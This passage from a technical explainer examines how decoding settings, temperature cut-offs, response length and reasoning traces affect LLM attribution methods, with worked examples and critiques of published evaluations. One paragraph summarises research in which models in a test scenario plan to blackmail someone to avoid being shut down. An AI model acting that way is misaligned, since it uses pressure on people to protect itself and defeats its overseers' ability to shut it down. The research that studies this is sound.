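For SHAP and gradient × input, with ρ = 0.42, that limit is 0.84. High agreement does not guarantee any minimum correlation with the truth, since two methods can agree perfectly and both have zero correlation with it.

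## How do decoding settings change an attribution and its score?

Decoding settings such as temperature and top-p can affect an attribution in three ways. They influence which response the model writes, and therefore which text the attribution explains. They change the target score if the analyst applies them before computing probabilities. They also add noise if the attribution method has the model write a new response to each altered prompt.

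An analyst can avoid the changed score and the added noise by storing one response and using the model's unadjusted probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* defines token attribution as a function of the model, the input, the parts of the input that may receive credit, and the text already generated. The definition does not include decoding settings, so changing the temperature after the response is stored cannot change the attribution.

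### Which response the attribution explains

Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the model's most probable response. Suppose the first word of a model's answer is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it has two equally likely continuations, and after "No" it has only one. Greedy decoding picks "Yes" and produces a response with probability 0.3. The "No" response has probability 0.4, so it will be the most common in a large sample. Different prompt words probably favour "Yes" and "No", so attributions for the greedy response and the most common response can disagree even if both are correct.

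*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* covers both greedy and sampled responses, using seven prompts and eight small models. For each prompt and model, the researchers recorded the greedy response and the most frequent of 500 responses generated with top-p sampling. They then fed the tokens of the chosen response back to the model and read off their probabilities without further sampling, so top-p affected only the choice of text.

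Picking the most frequent response is less arbitrary than taking a single sample, but it works only for short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a particular 20-token response has a probability of about 1.2 per cent and should appear about six times in 500 samples. Even then, the attribution explains a text that the model rarely writes. A particular 100-token response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so all 500 samples would almost certainly differ and none would be the most frequent.

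### Temperature in the target score

At temperature T, the log-probability of the chosen token c is

log p_c = z_c/T − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Differentiating with respect to an entry x of an input embedding gives

∂ log p_c/∂x = (1/T) × (∂z_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The factor 1/T multiplies every word's gradient equally, so it can't change how the words rank. But the probabilities pⱼ inside the brackets also depend on T. Lowering the temperature reduces the weight of unlikely tokens, so a word that matters mainly because it rules out an unlikely token loses credit.

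The vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose strengthening word u lowers only the second token's logit, at a rate of 1, while strengthening word v lowers only the third token's logit, at a rate of 3. The gradients for the top token's log-probability are:

| Temperature | Gradient for u | Gradient for v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
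| 2 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Word u ranks first at a temperature of 0.5, and word v ranks first at temperatures of 1 and 2, although the model and the text are the same in all three rows. If there were only two possible tokens, temperature would multiply all the gradients for a single target token by the same number, so their order would not change.

Across a whole response, that number differs from token to token, so temperature can change the ranking of the prompt words even when each step has only two possible tokens. Suppose one generated token leads its only rival by 1 logit and another leads by 3. The same small change in the lead affects the log-probability of the less certain token 5.7 times as much as that of the more certain one at temperature 1, and 48 times as much at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts credit towards the prompt words that affect the model's least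 certain choices.

The difference between two tokens' logits avoids this problem, because temperature only divides it by T. For log-probabilities, the simplest remedy is to compute them at temperature 1, whatever temperature produced the response. But measuring how a word affects the chance that a deployed system writes a certain text requires probabilities computed at that system's temperature. The analyst should then report the temperature with the target score, because it is part of the attribution setting.

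### Cut-offs and repetition penalties

A tiny change in the logits can move a token across the top-k or top-p cut-off, and the score then jumps.

Suppose top-p is 0.9 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first two add up to 0.91, so the third is dropped and the top token's probability rises to 0.731. If removing a prompt word changes the probabilities to 0.660, 0.235 and 0.105, the first two add up to only 0.895, so all three tokens stay and the top token's probability is 0.660. Its log-probability falls by 0.102 when the word is removed, but would have fallen by only 0.008 without the cut-off, so nearly all of the word's apparent influence comes from the cut-off.

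The jump is infinite if the removal pushes the target token out of the permitted set, because the token's probability becomes zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With top-k at 2, this happens when the target token falls from second to third place, even if its probability before truncation barely changes. Gradients, by contrast, don't capture the jump, because they describe only small changes within the current set of permitted tokens. For Integrated Gradients, this leaves a completeness residual like the one Nguyen found when a model switched experts.

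A repetition penalty can even give a word's attribution the wrong sign. Suppose the response contains a word from the prompt, and the software applies the penalty to prompt tokens too. With a penalty of 1.2, a logit of 2 falls to 1.67, and in the three-token vocabulary the word's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.59. Removing the word from the prompt lifts the penalty, and the probability returns to 0.67. A removal method would therefore score the word as making the response less likely, although the model's own logits never changed.

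### HETA's decoding sweep

Pramanik and colleagues measured how much decoding settings change the evaluation scores of HETA and nine other attribution methods. They tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, top-p values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, top-k values of 20, 50 and 100, and repetition penalties of 1.0 (no penalty) and 1.2. They ran each of the 54 combinations with three random seeds. For each of three metrics (Soft-NC, Soft-NS and DSA), they report the largest relative change across the grid. The table gives the range of these changes across the three metrics and, in the last column, across the nine other methods as well.

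| Model | HETA | Other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.6–0.8% | 2.1–3.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.7–0.9% | 2.1–4.2% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.8–0.9% | 2.6–4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8–0.9% | 2.8–5.2% |

Pramanik and colleagues conclude that HETA is effectively unaffected by decoding settings, while the other methods vary markedly. They say this is because HETA measures shifts in the whole distribution over next tokens, whereas the other methods depend more directly on sampled logits.

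That explanation does not fit attention rollout, which uses only attention weights. Decoding settings do not affect those weights for a given text, and DSA has no random component. Yet attention rollout's DSA changed by 2.1 to 2.9 per cent on the four models, so either the settings changed the text or something else differed between the runs. Repeating the sweep with stored responses would show which.

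The 54 combinations may also be less varied than they look. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.2, the top token has a probability of 0.993. All three top-p values then exclude every other token, so all nine combinations of top-p and top-k are equivalent to greedy decoding.

A larger problem is the use of percentages. A percentage is unstable when the score is near zero, and several methods have such scores. It also favours methods with high scores, because the same absolute change is a smaller share of a larger number. If the scores in the sweep were close to those in the paper's main results for Llama-3.1 70B, the percentages for Soft-NC imply the following absolute changes:

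| Method | Average Soft-NC | Largest relative change | Implied absolute change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HETA | 7.40 | 0.6% | 0.044 |
| Attention rollout | −1.48 | 2.3% | 0.034 |
| ContextCite | 1.07 | 2.6% | 0.028 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 2.7% | 0.004 |
| TDD-backward | −0.01 | 3.1% | 0.0003 |

TDD-backward passes a model's internal states through its output layer. HETA has the largest absolute change in this table, but it looks stable on this metric because its high score makes its relative change the smallest.

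The changes are also small compared with the reported limit on variation between repeated runs. Pramanik and colleagues report that the standard deviation of these scores over three runs was below 0.06. If decoding had no effect and the standard deviation were close to that limit, the largest of 54 three-run averages would typically differ from the overall mean by about 0.09, twice the biggest change in the table. The actual variation must therefore be smaller than the limit, but the limit alone isn't enough to tell whether any of the changes exceed noise. For TDD-backward, a change of 0.0003 would require scores that agree to three decimal places across all 54 combinations.

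The appendix reports a second test, with greedy decoding, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8. It gives the average change over the three metrics and four models, rather than the maximum. HETA again changed least, by 0.8 per cent, while the other methods changed by 2.4 to 4.2 per cent. Versions of HETA without one of its three components changed by 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. Attention rollout changed most, although in the sweep it had the second-smallest average change among the nine methods other than HETA. HETA's relative changes were therefore small in both tests, but which other methods were stable depended on the test.

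Neither test compares the attributions themselves. In the review of the dull, tedious film, a method could give all the credit to "dull" at one temperature and all of it to "tedious" at another. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency would be identical both times, because either word alone is enough for the answer. Averaging over prompts can also hide changes in individual scores. If one prompt's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while another's rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the average stays at 0.6. To find out whether decoding changes an explanation, an experimenter has to compare the word rankings for each prompt.

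### Re-scoring and regeneration

Some methods re-score the original response after changing the prompt, and others make the model regenerate it. These can give very different results for the same removal. Suppose a response consists of one token, and greedy decoding produces the new response:

| Effect of removing a word | Re-scoring: fall in log-probability | Regeneration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.41 | same response |
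| The token's probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48 and its only rival overtakes it | 0.08 | different response |

The word in the first row affects the model's probabilities more, but only the word in the second row changes what the user sees. With sampling at temperature 1, the result of regenerating the response is no longer all or nothing, but it is noisy. In the second row, two responses to the unaltered prompt would differ half the time.

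The two approaches often agree when a word matters a lot. In one experiment, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* replaced each prompt token with the most likely alternatives for its position, let the model respond again, and counted how many new responses matched the original exactly. Replacing tokens with attributions far from zero, positive or negative, produced fewer exact matches and more varied responses than replacing tokens with attributions near zero. Exact matching is strict, though, because a single changed comma counts as a different response.

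### How much noise regeneration adds

gSMILE regenerates the response for every altered prompt, and Dehghani and colleagues tested how much its attributions vary when nothing is changed on purpose. They ran the method ten times on "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 altered prompts each time, and computed the standard deviation of the words' scores across runs. It was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1.

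How often this noise changes the words' ranking depends on the gaps between their scores. In the made-up ROC example for this prompt, "What" scored 0.20 and "life" 0.15. If each score varies independently with a normal distribution, "life" would overtake "What" in about 30 per cent of runs at Llama's level of noise, 14 per cent at Claude's, and practically never at GPT-3.5's. Each swap would raise the ROC AUC from 0.875 to 1. An evaluation based on one run of gSMILE could therefore report either AUC for the same model and prompt.

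Dehghani and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gives the most deterministic and reliable attributions. Their test supports only the claim about determinism, and only for one prompt. But a model looks more consistent when sampled at a low temperature than at a high one, so the test can show a difference between the models only if they all used the same decoding settings. Consistency also doesn't show that attributions are accurate, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary scores would have a standard deviation of zero.

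The significance test built into gSMILE does not remove this noise. It pools the words of the original response and the new one, splits them at random 100,000 times, and counts how often a random split produces a larger distance than the actual split. This shows whether the two texts differ, but two samples from the same prompt can differ too. The experimenter also needs several responses to the original prompt to find out whether the altered prompt caused the difference.

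Sampling can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the difference in score between the full prompt and the empty one. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study the case where each subset of the prompt is scored by how similar its response is to the full prompt's response. The calculation uses the score of every intermediate subset more than once, and these uses cancel when the attributions are added up, provided the score is the same each time. If the model writes a new response for each use, the score can change and the uses may not cancel.

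Take two words, A and B. The full prompt always scores 1, the empty prompt 0.2 and B alone 0.4, but A alone scores 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second. A's Shapley value uses the first draw:

½(0.7 − 0.2) + ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.55

B's uses the second:

½(0.4 − 0.2) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.35

The attributions add up to 0.9 instead of 0.8. Naudot and colleagues correct the total by storing and reusing each subset's score. With 0.7 stored, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.25. With 0.5 stored, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.35. Both pairs add up to 0.8, but A's lead over B is 0.30 in the first and 0.10 in the second, so the attributions still depend on chance as much as before. To reduce that dependence, the analyst has to average several responses per subset. Averaging four halves the standard deviation but takes four times as much compute.

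Naudot and colleagues also prove that a word with no observed effect on any subset still gets a score of zero. They present this guarantee as conditional, because new samples will rarely give exactly equal scores with and without a word. Even an irrelevant word will therefore usually get a small positive or negative score.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise but may not eliminate it. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o repeatedly graded the same stored summaries, and the grades determined each source document's Shapley value. The values varied least at temperature 0 but still fluctuated noticeably, which the paper attributes to computational noise in the hardware.

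Hardware noise can also affect re-scoring. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order of addition. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports that a repeated prompt can therefore produce the same text with slightly different log-probabilities. The researchers fixed the decoding and used deterministic software settings and higher numerical precision, which made the calculations slower. These differences are usually too small to matter for important words, but they can reorder words whose attributions are close to zero.

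### Resampling whole continuations

Two 2025 papers treat variation between responses as part of what they measure. Both study reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One early sentence in that chain can change the rest of the text, and a stored response shows only one of the possible continuations.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of the reasoning affects the final answer. Their method has four steps:

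1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
3. Cut the reasoning just after the original sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

They compare the groups with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

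KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i without the sentence, and qᵢ is its share with the sentence. If two answers are equally common without the sentence, and the sentence makes the split 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence with no effect would still have an average divergence of about 0.01 between two groups of 100 answers, because their shares would differ by chance.

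Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model and ten hard mathematics problems, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that carried out calculations. Calculations had ranked highest in a simpler test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. The results probably differ because a plan makes the later calculations almost inevitable. A model forced to answer immediately can't carry out the plan, so the simpler test doesn't measure the plan's influence on those calculations.

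This kind of influence is a total effect, which includes everything the sentence leads the model to write later. Re-scoring a fixed response keeps those later sentences unchanged. Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and recording how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The direct and total effects had a rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

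When a model generates a new continuation after an experimenter removes an idea, it may write the idea again a few sentences later, a problem that doesn't arise in removal tests on stored responses. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea did not return, and measured its effect only in those continuations. In a scenario where models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

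They also compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones, both meant to discourage the blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences changed the outcome little on average, while some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten text may therefore make a model's reasoning seem less influential than it is, much as unnatural deletions can distort a removal test.

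Macar and colleagues also applied resampling to part of a prompt. The model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted, incorrect answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they took a chain of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, placed longer and longer pieces of this reasoning after the prompt, and resampled the rest 100 times.

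The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the pieces grew longer. The hint had influenced many small steps, and its influence remained in the text after the hint was removed. Walker and Ewetz object that an attribution misses this kind of indirect influence when it holds the earlier text fixed. Attributing the whole response would include it, but would mix influence on the answer with influence on the wording.

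Some questions can pass the 10-point cut-off by chance. If the model gives an answer 30 per cent of the time with or without the hint, two sets of 100 responses will still differ by more than 10 points in the selected direction about 6 per cent of the time. Sampling a second set of 100 responses without the hint would show how many questions pass by chance.

Resampling measures how a piece of text changes what the model tends to write or decide under particular decoding settings. It is the right way to find out whether a hint makes wrong answers more common. It doesn't show which words made one particular response likely; re-scoring does that more directly and with less compute. Resampling results also depend on temperature by design. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so a sentence that raises an answer's share from 50 to 80 per cent at temperature 0.6 might appear to have no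 effect or to determine the answer completely.

### Separating the sources of variation

To measure how much decoding matters, an experimenter has to separate the effect of the chosen response from the randomness of the attribution method. This takes three kinds of comparison, all with the same prompt and the same eligible words.

To measure the randomness of the method, the experimenter stores one response and repeats the attribution with different random seeds. In ContextCite, for example, the seed determines which sentences each trial removes. To measure the effect of the response, the experimenter keeps the attribution seed fixed, samples many responses at each decoding setting, and compares the resulting rankings of the prompt words. The experimenter also needs to compare responses from the same setting, because rankings from two responses at one temperature may differ as much as rankings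 from two responses at different temperatures.

The remaining comparison is a no-change control, in which the experimenter repeats the attribution with the same response and seed. Any disagreement between the two attributions must come from hardware noise or, if the method regenerates text, from new samples. For a method that regenerates text, the experimenter also needs repeated responses to the unaltered prompt, to measure how much responses differ when no word is removed.

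Suppose the average rank correlations are as follows:

| What differs between the two attributions | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.99 |
| Seed of the method | 0.92 |
| Response, both at temperature 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Response, both at temperature 1 | 0.66 |
| Response, one at each temperature | 0.67 |

With these invented numbers, the ranking would depend heavily on which response the analyst explains and hardly at all on the temperature used to generate it. An experimenter who took one response at each temperature would have seen only the 0.67 and might have wrongly concluded that temperature changed the ranking. If the last correlation were 0.40 instead, the two temperatures would be leading the model to write responses that depend on different words.

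To test whether temperature also affects the attribution through the target score, the experimenter can attribute one stored response twice, first using log-probabilities at temperature 1 and then at the temperature used to generate the response. The text and seed stay the same, so any difference between the two attributions beyond that seen in the no-change control comes from the score.

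## How does the length of the generated text change an attribution and its score?

An attribution method can give the same prompt sentence very different scores for a 4-token answer and a 40-token answer, even if both answers depend on that sentence. A longer response adds tokens to the target score and gives the model more of its own text to draw on. A length limit can also cut off the response before the part a user wants explained.

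### Adding up tokens or averaging them

Suppose removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the log-probability of one key token by 2 and leaves the others unchanged on average. Each token's log-probability also shifts for unrelated reasons, and these shifts are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Response length | Drop in the sum | Noise in the sum | Drop in the mean | Noise in the mean |
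| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 tokens | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 40 tokens | 2 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

The drop in the sum is the same at both lengths, but the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the length. Taking the mean divides both the drop and the noise by the length. With either score, the drop is 10 times the noise in the short response and about 3 times the noise in the long one, so averaging doesn't make the effect easier to detect. If the shifts have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the noise in the long response's sum rises from 0.63 to 1.4.

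For a single response, the sum and the mean rank the words of the prompt identically, because every score has the same divisor. They can disagree about which attribution method is better once an experimenter averages over responses of different lengths. In this example, each method's top-ranked sentence is removed from two prompts:

| | Drop, 4-token response | Drop, 40-token response | Average of sums | Average of means |
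| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| Method B | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

Method B scores better with sums because the long response dominates the average, while method A scores better with means because the short response dominates. Perplexity has the same weakness as the mean, since it is e raised to minus the mean log-probability. If the key token's log-probability falls by 2, perplexity rises by 65 per cent in a 4-token response and by 5 per cent in a 40-token one.

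Length can also change how the prompt's sentences rank. Suppose removing the sentence that supplies the key fact lowers one token by 2, while removing the sentence that sets the tone lowers every token by 0.06. In a 4-token response, the fact sentence scores 2 and the tone sentence scores 0.24. In a 40-token response, the fact sentence still scores 2, but the tone sentence scores 2.4 and ranks first. Both scores are correct for the whole response, but a user who wants to know where the fact came from needs a narrower target, such as the tokens that state it.

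Cohen-Wang and colleagues use such a target when they evaluate ContextCite. They split each response into sentences, attribute each one separately with the earlier text in place, and average the evaluation scores over the sentences. This prevents tokens elsewhere in the response from outweighing a key fact, but it also gives a filler sentence the same weight as the sentence with the answer.

ContextCite fits its surrogate to the logit of the response's probability p, which is close to log p when the response is long. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the figures are:

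| Response length | p | log p | Logit | Fall in the logit when log p falls by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 tokens | 0.41 | −0.89 | −0.37 | 2.47 |
| 40 tokens | 0.00013 | −8.93 | −8.93 | 2.00 |

The logit therefore behaves like the sum for long responses, and its noise grows with length in the same way. It also exaggerates changes in short responses that were already likely.

### Influence that passes through the response

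Suppose a prompt has one sentence naming a museum's director, Ana Ruiz, and the response mentions her twice. Removing the sentence might lower the log-probability of the first "Ruiz" by 4 and of the second by only 0.1, because the model can copy the name from its own earlier text. An attribution of the second mention alone would give the sentence almost no credit, even though the model would probably not have written the name without it.

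As a response gets longer, more of its tokens can resemble the second "Ruiz". Even in Nguyen's answers of at most 16 tokens, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the attribution. Re-scoring keeps those tokens fixed, but Liang and colleagues point out that the model's internal states at those positions can still change when the prompt changes.

Walker and Ewetz compare CAGE, which traces this indirect influence back to the prompt, with what they call row attribution, which adds up only the direct credit. If each row of a matrix A holds one generated token's credit, scaled to add up to 1, the total influence in CAGE is

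Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term A holds direct influence, A² holds influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because credit only ever flows to earlier tokens.

A response of three tokens shows the calculation. The prompt has two words, P and Q:

| Generated token | Credit to P | Credit to Q | Credit to token 1 | Credit to token 2 |
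| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Token 3's credit to the prompt depends on how many intermediate tokens the method follows:

| Paths included | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct only | 0 | 0.20 |
| Through at most one token | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Through at most two tokens | 0.53 | 0.47 |

P overtakes Q only in the last row, so a method that stops early can rank them differently from a method that follows every path.

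CAGE makes each row add up to 1, which discards the size of the raw scores. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 for a token become 0.67 and 0.33. The prompt therefore gets as much credit for a token that the model produced from memory as for one that it copied from a document. CAGE can rank the parts of a prompt, but the size of its scores can't show whether the prompt mattered.

### How much CAGE improves the scores

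Walker and Ewetz worked with sentences instead of tokens and combined CAGE with five existing attribution methods. In one test, they inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." among the real sentences of school mathematics problems. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the target was the sentence with its final answer. CAGE scored higher than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average and 134 per cent at most.

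Attribution coverage is the share of real sentences whose credit falls between half and one and a half times what each would get if the total were split equally among them. With four real sentences, each must receive between 0.125 and 0.375 of the total. Spreading credit evenly can therefore raise the score, as can assigning it accurately. In the paper's worked example, real sentences alternate with distractors. If the problem has four real sentences and three distractors, a rule that gives all seven the same credit (0.143 each) gets perfect coverage without running the model. CAGE's best average was 0.635. Passing credit through many intermediate sentences tends to even it out, so some of CAGE's gain may come from more even scores.

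Deletion tests provide better evidence, because flattening the scores without reordering them leaves the deletion area unchanged. CAGE had the better result in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main tables, which cover the mathematics problems, the multi-step question-answering dataset MoreHopQA, and a task of listing facts from the prompt. The 80 results share prompts and models, so they are not independent, and the gains vary a lot. With leave-one-out as the underlying method, the deletion area on the mathematics problems fell from 0.289 to 0.213 for a small Llama model. With another method, on the fact-listing task, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184.

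When the response is a single sentence, CAGE and row attribution are identical because there is no earlier generated text for influence to pass through, so an evaluation on one-sentence answers could not have detected any of these differences.

### Reasoning traces and long conversations

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before a short answer, so an attribution summed over the whole response mostly reflects influence on the reasoning. If a prompt sentence has an attribution of 0.01 for each of 2,000 reasoning tokens, its total is 20, ten times that of a sentence with an attribution of 2 for the answer alone. Part of the larger total may have little to do with the answer. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, which uses Integrated Gradients to measure each token's influence on the final answer, reports that only a small fraction of such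 traces contributes meaningfully to predicting it. Much of the rest is repetitive or unfinished. A passage with a small direct contribution can still matter, because a plan can shape the answer through the calculations that follow it.

FlashTrace, the method from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), starts from the answer and repeatedly traces the credit assigned to the reasoning back towards the prompt. The paper reports that even one such step improves faithfulness, and that FlashTrace is over 130 times as fast as existing methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that FlashTrace takes only a limited number of these steps, which matters when the chain of reasoning is longer than that.

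DeltaTrace, the method from Liang and colleagues, instead attributes the summed log-probability of the whole stored response. A prompt sentence that influenced only an early step is credited at that step, as the museum sentence is at the first "Ruiz", so the method doesn't need to trace its influence back from the answer. DeltaTrace had a smaller deletion area than FlashTrace (lower is better): 0.232 against 0.349 on difficult mathematics problems, and 0.070 against 0.128 on MoreHopQA. This test favours DeltaTrace because it uses that method's own target score and removal operator. But DeltaTrace also found more of the labelled evidence, 88 per cent against 77, on four variable-tracking tasks where both methods explained only the answer.

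In conversations with AI agents, each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so influence passes through several messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares ordinary attribution, which scores all earlier messages at once, with a recursive version that traces each intermediate reply back through its own context. On TauBench, one of its two datasets, the recursive version found 87 per cent of labelled source messages on average, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary attribution, when the underlying scores came from attention or AT2. Ordinary attribution gave a non-zero score to fewer than 20 per cent of sources two steps from the final message, while the recursive version did so for more than 50 per cent of sources at every distance.

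The same paper applied recursion to a text-similarity scorer that uses no information from inside the model, and the scorer's share on TauBench rose from 40 to 77 per cent. Much of the benefit of recursion may therefore come from following the structure of the conversation. Following that structure helps to find a source, but the resulting improvement is weaker evidence that the method measures influence on the model.

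### Scoring only some of the tokens

Pramanik and colleagues avoid the problem of varying answer length on their own dataset by explaining only the first token of each answer. This makes every target the same size but leaves later tokens unexplained. If the model answers "In the leaves" instead of "Leaves", the attribution explains only the word "In". The test also can't show how a method handles text the model has already generated, because nothing has been generated before the first token.

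For classification, Huang and Chan score only the label word. For open-ended responses, they compute their corrected versions of Soft-NC and Soft-NS at every fifth generated token and average the results. In a 40-token response this covers eight tokens, so a single key token has a one in five chance of being scored. In the example with a drop of 2, the average drop over the scored tokens is 0.25 if the key token is included and 0 if it isn't. Over many responses the average is 0.05, the same as the mean over all tokens, but with more noise.

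Both measures also divide by the effect of zeroing the input. If the experimenter zeroes only the prompt, the effect can become very small late in a response, when the model relies on the text it has already generated. Suppose removing the important words changes the probabilities by 0.03 at both an early token and a late one, while zeroing the prompt changes them by 0.60 at the early token and 0.02 at the late one. Soft-NC is then 0.05 at the early token and 1.5 at the late one, so the average mostly reflects the late token, where the prompt had less influence.

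In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compute an attribution at every generated token and keep the best result. Their method, MACS, starts with the newest position's attention to each prompt token. In each layer, it takes the highest value across the attention heads and mixes in a small constant. It then multiplies these values across layers, so a prompt token scores high only if at least one head in nearly every layer attends to it strongly.

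MACS also spreads the attention paid to earlier generated tokens evenly over the prompt, to account for indirect influence. An even spread can't show which prompt words the influence came from. Leaving this step out changed the main result only from 0.601 to 0.600.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which the chosen answers appear word for word in a passage. The passages averaged 169 tokens, and responses could be up to 256 tokens long. At each generated token, they computed the average precision of MACS's ranking against labels marking the answer's tokens in the passage. They took the highest value across all generated tokens as the question's score, then averaged the scores over the questions.

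They also ran a removal test, in which they blocked the model's attention to up to 20 per cent of the passage and had it generate a new response. They then measured how similar the new response was to the original. The removal score in the table is the area under the similarity curve when the least important tokens are blocked first, minus the area when the most important are blocked first. AttnLRP passes the output score back through the layers using fixed rules, and AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time.

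| Method | Average precision at the best token | Removal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |

Taking the maximum favours long responses, because each extra token is another chance of a good ranking. For a passage of 100 tokens with one labelled, random scores drawn afresh at each generated token would give these averages:

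| Generated tokens | Average precision at the best one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.79 |

The effect is smaller for real attributions because they change less from one token to the next, but it differs between methods. AtMan produces one set of scores for the whole response, so it has only one chance at a high score, while MACS has one per token. A fair random baseline has to draw new scores at every token and take the maximum as well.

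Users also can't obtain the maximum themselves, since they would need the labels to know which generated token to look at. The attribution at that token may also explain a word other than the answer. In the paper's example, the question asks which country Normandy is in, and MACS highlights "France" in the passage while the model is still writing "Normandy is located in", before it reaches the answer. The evaluation counts this as a success.

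MACS reached its best score before the answer began in 97.68 per cent of cases. Lan and colleagues see this as a sign that the model looks up the answer in advance. That is plausible, but the figure should be compared with chance. In a five-token response that ends with a one-token answer, a randomly chosen token comes before the answer 80 per cent of the time.

The removal test uses scores averaged over all the generated tokens, so the two columns of results evaluate different attributions. MACS scores best against the labels, but in the removal test its difference from AttnLRP is well within the confidence intervals of about ±0.02.

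### Cut-offs and positions

An analyst can explain only the part of a response that the model generates before reaching the length limit. If the model would give its answer at token 300 and the limit is 256, the attribution covers only text that comes before the answer. Dropping unfinished responses leaves too many short ones in the sample, while keeping them mixes targets that include an answer with targets that don't. Complete responses also have an end marker, which Liang and colleagues count as part of the target. An instruction such as "keep your response short" can then receive credit for making the model stop, but only if the response finished within the limit.

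To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter can store one long response and score it at several cut-offs, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The question and the text stay the same, so question difficulty can't explain a difference between cut-offs. In a left-to-right model, one run on an altered prompt provides the log-probabilities for every cut-off, so scoring more cut-offs requires no extra leave-one-out runs.

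The ranking of the prompt's sentences may change between cut-offs for good reasons. If the first half of a response covers a company's history and the second half its finances, different source passages should come first. At each cut-off, the experimenter should check how well the attribution predicts how removing sentences from the prompt affects the text up to that point, compared with a random ordering.

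Results for separate blocks of tokens (1–25, 26–50 and so on) can reveal failures that cumulative cut-offs hide. A method that works well for the first 100 tokens but no better than chance for the next 100 can still score well at the 200-token cut-off. Every block should include the same responses. Otherwise the later blocks cover only the questions that led to long responses, and a decline in score across blocks may just reflect the change in questions.

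### Task difficulty and the length of the prompt

A comparison of short and long responses is usually also a comparison of easy and hard questions. Suppose a method has an average AUC of 0.80 on easy questions and 0.60 on hard ones, regardless of response length. If 90 per cent of the short responses and 20 per cent of the long ones answer easy questions, the averages are 0.78 for short responses and 0.64 for long ones. The difference of 0.14 looks like an effect of length but comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

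Some of DeltaTrace's results show how many things can change together. In one group of tasks, Qwen3-8B had to look up two, four or eight items in a long prompt:

| Items requested | Evidence found in the top 10% of tokens | Deletion area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 67% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 47% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 14% | 0.43 |

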